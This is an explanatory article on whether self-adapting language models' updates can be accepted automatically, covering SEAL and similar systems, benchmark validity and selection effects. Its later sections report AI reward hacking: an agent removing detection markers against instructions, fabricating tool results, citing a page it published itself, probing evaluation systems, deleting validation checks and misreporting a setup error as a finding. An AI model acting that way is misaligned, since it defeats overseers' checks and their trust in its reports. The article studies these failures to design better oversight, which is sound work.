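# Can self-adapting language models be updated automatically? Evaluation, batching and human review

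## What a self-made update is and what has to be decided about it

A self-adapting language model proposes changes to itself that last beyond the current task. It may change its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input text into output text, or the written instructions it works under. Each proposed change is called an update. Research groups have built such models in several forms, and at least one company retrains a commercial model on its users' reactions, sometimes several times a day. For every update, these groups and companies have to decide whether to let it replace the version already in use, called the incumbent.

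### Why models normally stay frozen

Most models do not change after release. In pretraining, a developer starts with random weights and gradually adjusts them until the model predicts a huge collection of text well. More training follows, much of it based on people's ratings of the model's answers, to make the model behave acceptably. Then the developer stops adjusting the weights, tests the result and releases it as a numbered version. If a user points out a mistake, the correction lasts only for that conversation. Products that seem to remember their users keep notes in a separate database and give them to the model as text, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer. To improve the model itself, the developer has to train it again and release another version.

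The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this throws away the most valuable data. Deployment is the only way to find out what goes on inside the organisations that use a model, what they use it for, and which mistakes it makes there. For many skills, there is no substitute for this data. A developer can have a thousand copies of a model attempt the same programming task, but nobody can rerun a court case or an election that way. Patel also estimates that a lab uses 30 to 50 percent of its computing power to serve users, which currently does little to improve the model.

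Patel also gives the counter-argument that a model may never need to change its weights if its context window (the text it can take into account at once) can hold six months of experience on the job. He doubts this because stored text grows with every user and every lesson, while learning compresses what it takes in. Even if he is wrong, changes would still need vetting, because experience that a system saves as text and feeds back to the model also has a lasting effect on how the model behaves.

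There are good reasons to freeze a model. According to Transformer, if a model learned from every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and enough updates, even well-meaning ones, would probably make it lose its original training. In IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*, IBM architect Gabe Goodhart gives a reason closer to what customers care about, saying, "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." Test results still apply to a model as long as it stays frozen, but once it updates itself, someone has to test it again to know whether they still hold.

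### Proposer, evaluation and gate

The process can be split into three parts. A proposer suggests a change to the model. An evaluation runs the changed model on some problems and produces a score. A gate, which is a rule or procedure, uses the score to accept or reject the update. The simplest kind, a greedy gate, accepts any update that scores even slightly higher than the current model. Greedy gates are common in research systems.

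*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the loop slightly differently, into diagnosing failures, proposing edits, validating them and deploying the result. Its validation stage covers both the evaluation and the gate. Keeping the two apart has some value because the same score can lead to opposite decisions. For example, a gain of a tenth of a point passes a greedy gate but fails one that requires a full point.

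It also matters who controls each part of the process. The model usually proposes the update, and the danger is that it also gains control of the evaluation. Shah and Kathrotia want grading scripts and logs kept in read-only storage outside the proposer's reach, so that it cannot pass a test by rewriting the test or inventing the log. Less obviously, a model can also control the gate. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), outside software scored each edit on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it. Over eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. That record is fairly cautious, but it depended on the model's own caution, and an update that made the model less cautious would loosen any later gate that the updated model controlled.

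### SEAL, step by step

The standard example of a self-adapting model is SEAL, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues built at MIT and described in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). They tested it on absorbing facts from a passage, which shows the mechanism best, and on solving visual puzzles from a few examples.

A self-made update starts with a context, in this case a passage from SQuAD, a collection of encyclopedia passages with questions and reference answers. The model reads the passage and writes a self-edit, which is text that it will be trained on. It is prompted to write the self-edit as a list of the passage's implications. If the passage is about a bridge that opened in 1932, one line might be that nobody could have driven across it in 1930.

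SEAL then fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, which means giving it a brief round of extra training. To save compute, it keeps the model's existing weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA. The updated model answers the questions without seeing the passage, so the facts have to come from its weights. A separate model, GPT-4.1, marks the answers against the reference answers, and the reward is the share it marks correct.

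Write $\theta$ for the current weights, $SE$ for the self-edit and $\tau$ for the test that comes with the context. Fine-tuning gives new weights $\theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, SE)$, and the basic form of the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \theta' \text{ does better on } \tau \text{ than } \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is the greedy rule again, since any improvement counts. For the passages, the researchers used a stricter version that rewarded only the best of five self-edits.

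SEAL uses the reward to train the model to write better self-edits. In one round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. SEAL fine-tunes and tests the model on each self-edit three times, keeps the best one per passage, and then fine-tunes the model on those 50 winners, which makes it more likely to write similar ones in future. The 750 cycles of fine-tuning and testing take about six hours on two high-end GPUs. SEAL discards the trial weights from these cycles and starts the next round with the model fine-tuned on the winners.

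In SEAL, the reward for a self-edit depends on the weights the model had when it wrote the edit, so a reward from an older version can be out of date. Zweiger and colleagues therefore scored self-edits only against the current model. Any update is likewise scored in combination with a particular incumbent model, so its score is out of date once the incumbent changes.

After two rounds, the researchers measured accuracy on 974 questions about 200 passages not used in training, once with a separate update for each passage and once with a single update covering all 200.

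| What the model trained on | One passage per update | 200 passages in one update |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage plus its own implications, before reward training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage plus implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The main result is the rise from 33.5% to 47.0%. Having the model write out implications accounts for 6.2 points of the gain, and reward training adds the other 7.3. SEAL leads the much larger GPT-4.1 by only about seven questions out of 974 in the first column, but its lead in the second is more convincing.

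SEAL was also tested on puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that links them. Here the self-edit was a choice of settings, such as which rotated or resized copies of the examples to train on and at what learning rate. After reward training, 72.5% of self-edits (29 of 40) led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. But the model wrote five self-edits for each of only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a model of its size could solve them with the right settings. The 72.5% should therefore not be read as a score on ARC. The models were also small, with one billion parameters for the puzzles and seven billion for the passages, and the figures are now out of date, though the mechanism is less so.

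The most important fact about SEAL for automatic updating is that every reward needed a ready-made test with known answers. Each passage came with questions and each puzzle with its solution. Zweiger and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation (along with the gradual loss of earlier material as edits accumulate), because most text comes with no such test. They suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in context. That would get around the shortage, but the model would then be helping to evaluate its own updates. If it misread the passage, it could write false implications and then questions that reward them.

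### Other kinds of update

In SEAL, the model writes text and the ordinary training procedure determines how the weights change. Zhang and Li (2026) remove the training step in *Recursive Self-Editing*. In their system, SelfWrite, a 27-billion-parameter model studies its own right and wrong answers to maths problems, inspects its own weights, and writes a short program that alters them directly. Fan and colleagues did much the same. SelfWrite stores every accepted edit as a program and a compact block of numbers that a person can audit or revert, and Fan and colleagues compare undoing an edit to reverting a commit, the unit of change in software version control. However, a person can read an edit without knowing what it will do. The most successful edit in Fan and colleagues' experiments adds 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type. Any programmer can understand that change, but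 it gives almost no idea of how the model will now answer a question about, say, tax law.

Edits to instructions change the harness, the layer of prompts, tools and control code that lets a model act as an agent, and leave the weights unchanged. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model gets a summary of its own failed runs and proposes small changes, such as creating required output files earlier or breaking off a loop of failing commands. These updates are the easiest to inspect, since many are plain sentences that a person can read and delete. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) gives this as its main reason for keeping the model fixed while its rules change. It also concedes that the system cannot detect damage from a new rule to behaviour that the stored test cases don't cover.

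Continual training on user feedback is at the other end. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding model Composer as often as every five hours. Cursor turns users' reactions to the model into rewards, adjusts all of its weights, runs regression tests and deploys the result. The update is only loosely self-made, because the training pipeline produces it and the model just supplies the behaviour that users react to, but the final decision, whether to deploy it, is the same. Such an update is also nearly unreadable, because no text or code states what changed.

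Undoing the latest update is simple for all of these, if someone kept the previous version. Older updates are harder to remove, except from a list of instructions, where a person can delete one months later and keep the others. In SelfWrite, each edited model writes the next edit, so removing the second of four edits leaves two that the model designed for weights that no longer exist. Feedback training produces no separate piece to remove, so the only option is to restore an earlier version and lose everything the model has learned since.

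### Accept, hold or reject

Each update can be accepted automatically, held for a person to review, or rejected. Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm every new version a model makes of itself before anyone uses it. SelfWrite merged its edits without this step. The number of updates is a reason to automate, since a single round of SEAL produces 250 self-edits and nobody is going to study them one by one. Whether automation is safe depends mostly on the evaluation.

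The gate set is the set of problems whose scores decide whether an update is accepted. The test set is a different set, used only for reporting results. SelfWrite keeps the two separate, with 500 maths problems in each. In every generation the model produces eight candidate edits, and the one with the largest gain on the gate set is applied to the weights. Over five generations, accuracy rose by 2.50 points on the gate set, from 73.95% to 76.45%, and by 1.45 points on the test set, from 76.30% to 77.75%. A larger gain on the gate set is expected, because picking the best of eight favours edits that happen to suit those 500 problems, though with sets this small, part of the gap could be luck. The test-set gain is the better estimate of what the edits achieved.

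Problems labelled "held-out" can still function as part of the gate set. Self-Harness reports large gains on held-out tasks, such as a rise from 40.5% to 61.9% for the model MiniMax M2.5 on a benchmark of command-line work. The model never sees records of its attempts at those tasks. But the gate accepts an edit only if the score rises on the held-in or held-out tasks and falls on neither, so the held-out tasks help to choose the edits. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole 21-point gain, but the gain is not an independent measurement.

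A higher score raises two questions that are often confused. One is whether the score rose by more than chance would produce. A language model picks its words partly at random, and any set of problems is only a sample of those it will meet, so scores vary even when the model hasn't improved. SelfWrite's third accepted edit raised the gate score by 0.10 points. With 500 problems and four answers to each, that is a net gain of two correct answers in 2,000, and the greedy gate accepted it. Two answers are too few to tell whether this was a false acceptance, an update accepted without improving the model's true performance.

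The other question is whether a higher score means a better model. Fan and colleagues' best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new maths problems with eight answers each. Their statistical test puts the probability of a gain this large arising by chance below one in 100,000, so the first question has a clear answer. But their grading counts an answer as wrong if the model is still reasoning when it reaches a limit of 16,384 tokens (word fragments), and the edited model reaches that limit less often. At least some of the gain therefore comes from finishing in time. That is a real improvement for a customer who pays by the token, but the model's ability to solve harder problems may have improved by much less than 6.6 points, and the test gives almost no evidence about its performance outside maths.

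More test data can help show whether a gain is due to chance, but not whether the score reflects what users need. Another ten thousand maths problems would measure the gain in maths very precisely, but they wouldn't measure performance on tax law. An automatic gate can check every update against chance without human review, because the check is a calculation. Whether the score reflects what users need is a judgement about the test, which a person can make once for many updates before the loop starts. That judgement no longer applies when the updates begin to change what the score measures, for example because the model has found a way to raise the score without doing the task.

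## Choosing what to measure: benchmark gains and real gains

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers want to know how well a model will do the work its users bring to it, but they cannot measure this directly because the work is varied, it changes from month to month, and most of it has no answer key. They use the benchmark score as a proxy, much as employers use exam results to predict how well a student will do a job.

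Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers intended, and many researchers think benchmarks don't have enough of it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings, from biased datasets to scores that don't separate signal from noise. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). A gate depends on a narrower property, which is whether updates that raise the score also make users better off.

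### How scores and usefulness come apart

A benchmark score can mislead even when nobody has gamed the test, most simply because its coverage is narrow. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks that index down by field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A software company that chose by the overall score would have chosen the weaker model for its purpose. Similarly, an update that gains three points in maths and loses two in programming could raise the average while making the model less useful to that company.

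Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can grade. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this tilts them towards clear-cut problems and away from messy real work. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, acknowledges that automatic scoring of its own tasks restricts the format of solutions and reduces the need for value judgements, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. None of those tasks involves working with other agents. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, gives the model every detail it needs in the prompt, although finding those details is a large part of most jobs. An update that made a model worse at finding them would therefore not lower its GDPval score.

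Public benchmarks can also leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. The benchmarks are on the web, where developers collect training text, and a model trained on a question and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to solve similar problems. According to Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, OpenAI said in February 2026 that contamination and faulty test design limit how well SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, can measure the best models.

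Contamination is worse for a self-adapting model than for a frozen one. If the incumbent was trained on the test questions, so was the updated model, and the leak inflates both scores. But an update may introduce the questions, either because the model collected them while gathering its own training text or because a user pasted them into a conversation. Then only the updated model's score is inflated, and the leak looks like progress. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends preparing for contamination in advance. A gate could search each update's training data for the gate set's questions, though a simple search would miss paraphrases.

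Answer keys also contain mistakes, sometimes many. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks and found that only 12 contained real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. The rest came from ambiguous questions, incorrect reference answers and graders that rejected correct responses. On one of the benchmarks, CritPt, a leading model had scored about 32%. It scored 94.4% on the 54 problems that remained after the audit, but the two figures aren't comparable because the second covers fewer problems and allows four attempts at each. If a gate set had this many flaws, a better model would have almost no real errors left to fix, and most of the remaining gains would go to updates that agreed with the key's mistakes.

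Finally, models can score so high on a benchmark that it has little or no room to show further gains. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, according to the newsletter Latent Space. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, and describes these scores as the ceiling of what the tests can measure. A gate that used ExploitBench could detect only declines in such a model, not improvements.

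A benchmark starts to lose sensitivity well before scores reach 100%. The commentator Zvi, in *AI #195*, points out that scores on a fixed benchmark tend to follow an S-shaped curve, because its easy and hard questions usually differ less in difficulty than its builders think. If all the problems are about equally hard and a model solves a share $p$ of them, then on the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, a small gain in ability raises the score in proportion to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.023 at 97.6%, so an improvement that would add one point at 50% adds less than a tenth of a point at 97.6%.

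Very hard tests can also miss real gains by models with low scores. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, consists of 206 long tasks in eleven professional fields. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law when the test came out, according to Under30CEO. An update that got a model from a tenth of the way through a finance task to halfway would therefore not have raised its score.

### Studies that measured the gap

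The best measurements come from programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source projects. The model receives an issue's description and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. As Epoch AI explains, the grader then runs tests that failed before the human fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

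METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these results with the judgement of project maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 issues, and 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they approved only 68% of the human ones.

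METR treated that 68% as the best score possible with such noisy judgements and divided the models' approval rates by it, so a raw 34% becomes 50%. After this correction, the models still scored 24.2 points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a few minutes of editing might correct, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the issue.

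The differences between successive models matter more for a gate than the average gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 patches that passed the tests, and Claude 4 Opus had 60. But the share that maintainers would accept hardly rose, because the extra patches that passed the tests mostly failed on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed only three more and improved mainly in code quality, which the tests don't measure. A gate that used the tests alone would have recorded a large gain at the first step and almost none at the second, nearly the opposite of what the maintainers found. The samples are small, so the exact pattern may not replicate.

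METR cautions that each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, as a human contributor would, and that better prompting might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the 24 points are probably out of date. However, the grader's errors were mostly in passing patches that should have failed. When maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI has warned that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change, so this result is somewhat reassuring about SWE-bench Verified.

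An earlier and smaller comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's own staff checked 15 patches by hand and found that none was ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair a patch, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Repair time is a sensible unit for a gate, because useful but unfinished work gets partial credit and every fault adds to the time.

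Epoch AI tried something similar with its own office work, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the output against the requirements that an employee would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back, and the missing 35% may well be the harder part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

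Epoch tested newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but when graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of the six models Epoch tested in that round met the standard for employees.

These two rounds also allow a rare comparison of consecutive versions of one model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, which put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments, and 6.2 points above it on an internal test of longer projects. Epoch's graders gave both versions 65%. OpenAI's gains may not have carried over to Epoch's work, but a test of about a dozen tasks could also easily miss a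 five-point improvement.

Hand grading doesn't settle which model is better for everyone, either. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, the reverse of Epoch's order. The comparison isn't quite even, since Fable's score leaves out nine of the 122 tasks, but the larger reason for the reversal may be that the two tests contain different work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. A model's usefulness depends on who is using it, so whoever builds a gate has to decide which users' needs it should measure.

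### What benchmark scores do predict

Over longer periods, benchmark scores have been a fairly good guide to real gains. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid work rather than exam questions. It gives them 240 freelance projects from 23 fields, for which people originally earned a total of $143,991, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. According to Scale AI, the best agent at launch in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, mostly cheap ones worth $1,720 in all, or 1.2% of the total value. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Someone who predicted from rising benchmark scores in 2025 that models would soon do far more paid work would have been right.

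The Remote Labor Index also matches the Epoch Capabilities Index in placing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra about level. Mantell and Stewart report that the two models shared first place on Epoch's index in October, and Anthropic's table gives both about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. An overall scale like Epoch's would make little sense if benchmarks didn't tend to rise together.

Other tests built from real tasks also show gains. OpenAI asked about 100 ChatGPT users to write down everyday tasks they wanted help with and the criteria for a good result. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3% on the resulting test and GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that task in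 its daily work.

The maintainers in METR's study also accepted more patches from newer models than from older ones. Their acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. So the study gives strong evidence of a gap between tests and maintainers, but only weak evidence that the gap was growing. METR says that benchmarks are informative and that people can use them to compare models.

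### Why a one-point gain is weaker evidence

A gate usually compares the current model with a slightly altered copy, rather than with a model from another generation. A benchmark that ranks generations correctly can be unreliable for differences this small.

A new generation of models usually improves at maths, programming and office work together because its training is better across the board. A single update has no such common cause. It may change how long the model reasons or how it formats its answers, which can help on one kind of test but not on others. For example, the maths edit in Fan and colleagues' experiments improved results partly because the model finished before reaching the token limit.

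Write the change in score as

$$\Delta s = \Delta u + \Delta d,$$

where $\Delta u$ is the change in usefulness, expressed in score points, and $\Delta d$ is the part of the change that is peculiar to this benchmark. If both parts are normally distributed around zero and independent, with standard deviations $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_d$, the average real gain behind an observed gain is

$$E[\Delta u \mid \Delta s] = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_d^2}\,\Delta s.$$

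A benchmark that ranks different models well can rank versions of the same model poorly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the differences in usefulness between models on the market have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the benchmark's peculiarities add error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between score and usefulness is then 0.98, and the higher-scoring of two models is the more useful one about 94% of the time. For versions of one model, suppose the standard deviations are 0.5 points for usefulness and 1 point for the error. The correlation falls to 0.45, and the higher-scoring version is the more useful one only 65% of the time. An observed gain of one point then corresponds to an average real gain of 0.2 points.

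There is much less real difference to detect in the second case, although the benchmark is equally good in both and its peculiar part is smaller in the second. The calculation also leaves out the sampling noise that comes from using a limited number of problems.

Keeping the highest-scoring of several candidates, as SelfWrite does, worsens the odds further because it favours changes with a large $\Delta d$. If the model also trains on the results, as SEAL does, it gradually learns what this benchmark rewards. The real values of $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_d$ differ between systems, and a developer can estimate them only by measuring a number of updates with both the benchmark and something closer to users' work.

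### Choosing a measure for a gate

Someone building a gate can choose between four main kinds of measure.

| Measure | Cost | Delay | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Computing time only | Minutes to hours | Work it doesn't cover; leaked questions |
| Private task set | High to build, low to run | Minutes to hours, once built | Work its builders didn't think of; changes in what users do |
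| Expert grading | Paid time for every answer | Days to weeks | Faults the experts miss or disagree about |
| User outcomes | Little per answer, but users bear the mistakes | Hours for reactions, months for consequences | Harm that users don't notice, or even like |

A public benchmark is the cheapest option and lets a developer compare a model with other people's, but it needs checking before anyone relies on it. Mantell and Stewart report that, of eight benchmarks Epoch AI had newly reviewed in October 2026, it verified one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four. A public benchmark is a poor choice as the only basis for accepting updates, because the model can come across its questions anywhere on the web.

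A private task set can match the work that matters and is much less likely to leak, but it is expensive to write. For its everyday-task test, OpenAI surveyed around 4,000 people before the smaller group wrote the tasks, and required those writers to show that they knew what a right answer looked like. Private answer keys can be as faulty as public ones, so it is worth having an expert read the answers from strong models that the key marks wrong, as the Yale group did. The set also goes out of date. A coding assistant's users may move to a new programming language within a year, while the gate still tests skill in the old one.

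Experts can judge qualities that test scripts don't check, such as whether a chart is cluttered, but they are slow and they disagree. In METR's study, they rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. On part of GDPval, human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO. Replacing experts with a language model saves money but introduces a different bias, since Hong found that models rated their own output above better human work. An updated model therefore shouldn't grade itself, and using a closely related model is not much safer.

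User outcomes are the closest measure of real gains, and they can contradict all the less direct measures. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. As weaker evidence, Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative despite the model's high intelligence, because it often misjudged what users wanted. Cursor gets enough quick reactions from users to retrain its coding model several times a day, but a user who accepts a piece of code may not discover for months that it is hard to maintain. Reactions can also reward the wrong behavior, as they did in 2025 when OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

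For most self-adapting models, a private task set is the most practical basis for the gate, because it is the only measure in the table that is both close to users' work and fast enough to score every candidate. Experts couldn't review all of the hundreds of candidates in a round of SEAL, but they can check a sample of accepted updates by comparing answers from the incumbent and the updated model without knowing which is which. If the experts stop preferring the versions with higher scores, the developer should stop using that score to accept updates until someone finds out why.

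## Scores that rise because the model games or recognises the test

A benchmark can track usefulness well until someone starts using it to choose updates. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the usual statement of this problem, Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed the effect in monetary policy, and the wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Every gate turns its score into a target, because it keeps updates that raise the score and discards the rest. The score can then stop tracking usefulness even if neither the model nor its developer is trying to cheat.

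### How selection favours errors in the measure

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose again that updates to one model differ in usefulness with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that the benchmark's peculiarities add an error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, a fifth of any observed gain is then real. If a gate keeps the best of $n$ candidates, the winner's expected gain in score is

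$$E[\Delta s_{\text{best}}] = m_n\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.12\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the average of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution (1.42 for 8 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000). Four fifths of that gain is error. It is also a lasting error, unlike the luck of a particular run, so repeating the same benchmark would not reveal it.

In this mild case, the best of 1,000 candidates really is better than the best of eight, although its score exaggerates the improvement fivefold. But the calculation assumes that large errors are extremely rare, and a flaw in the scoring can add many points at once. Suppose one update in 200 exploits such a flaw, raising its score by about 10 points but making the model one point less useful.

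| Candidates | Winner's score gain, no exploits | Winner's real gain, no exploits | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's average real gain, exploits included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 4% | 0.27 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 0.56 | 39% | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.72 | 99% | −0.99 |

The exploits hardly matter with eight candidates, but with 1,000 the gate almost always installs one, so searching more candidates with the same measure has made the result worse.

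Ordinary candidates in this example would almost never gain more than five points, so a simple safeguard would be to hold any update with an unusually large gain until someone has looked at it. That would catch the ten-point exploits but not one that gained two points.

### Updates that exploit the scoring

Reward hacking means raising a score in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task better. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a well-documented case in a system that modifies itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues used benchmark scores instead. Their agent edits its own tools, prompts and procedures, while the underlying language model stays frozen. The system tests each new version on programming problems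 and keeps every version that can still edit code, so even a version that scored poorly can be the starting point for later ones.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. At least part of that improvement was general, because the same agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a programming benchmark not used in the search, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. A trick that exploits one grader is unlikely to work on a different one, so a second benchmark is a useful independent check as long as the developer doesn't also use it to choose updates.

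The hacking happened in a separate experiment, in which the researchers asked the system to fix one of its own faults. When the language model's context grew very long, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without running the tool. In one log it described six passing tests when it had run none. To measure this, the researchers had the agent's software add special markers to the record whenever a tool ran. The model tended to copy the markers when it made up a call, so a checking function looked for them in the model's own text.

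Over 150 rounds, one version scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means, such as deleting tool results when no tool had run. Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model then had nothing to copy and the check found nothing, but the fault remained, so any gate that ranked the two versions by score would have picked the wrong one.

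Zhang and colleagues hid the checking function from the agent and saw more hacking when they left it visible. Hiding it did not prevent all hacking because the check depended on markers that the agent's own code produced. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a similar weakness. OpenAI asked an unreleased agent to list lakes above a certain size and cite a web page. The agent found the right lakes but could not supply the citation, so it published its answer online and cited that page.

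So both the grader and the evidence it relies on have to be outside the model's control. In the marker experiment, for instance, the sandbox (the isolated environment in which the agent ran) could have recorded each tool call itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest going further and building a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest, and that the agent can never modify.

Keeping test problems hidden is the usual way to stop a model from memorising answers, but an agent that can search files or the web may still find a solution during the test. The US standards agency NIST calls this solution contamination and gives SWE-bench Verified as an example. Restricting the agent's access helps if the restriction holds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a task that a setup error had made impossible. The model used an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation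 systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The attempt set off an alarm and did no damage, but AISI thought it could have worked on less secure systems.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security startup Gray Swan published a tracker of cheating and other risks in December 2026. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1%. At the high end, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

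The low rates are encouraging, and the spread suggests that developers have a lot of influence over this behaviour. AISI reached a similar conclusion in July, after running five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. All five tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1% according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The more capable models didn't consistently cheat more, and AISI attributes the differences mainly to training. Its percentages aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks differed.

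Even a rate of 0.8% is high for a gate that tests hundreds of candidates. If self-edits exploited their scoring at that rate, a SEAL round of 250 would contain two exploits on average, and 87% of rounds would contain at least one. The true rate for self-made updates could be lower, because writing a list of implications offers fewer chances to cheat than operating a computer does. It could also be higher, because Gray Swan points out that models often learn to cheat in training that rewards them for passing a check, and a self-adapting model may go through such training repeatedly.

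Developers can also look for exploits directly. AISI uses a language model to read each run's reasoning and actions, supplements this with manual review, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor misses some cases. OpenAI gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), those audits found models that had removed validation checks blocking their progress, and others that had fabricated records without telling the user. These audits require far more computing power than a benchmark run, so they make more sense for updates that have already passed the gate than for every candidate. An audit that finds no exploits is only weak evidence that the model has none.

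### Models that write or grade their own tests

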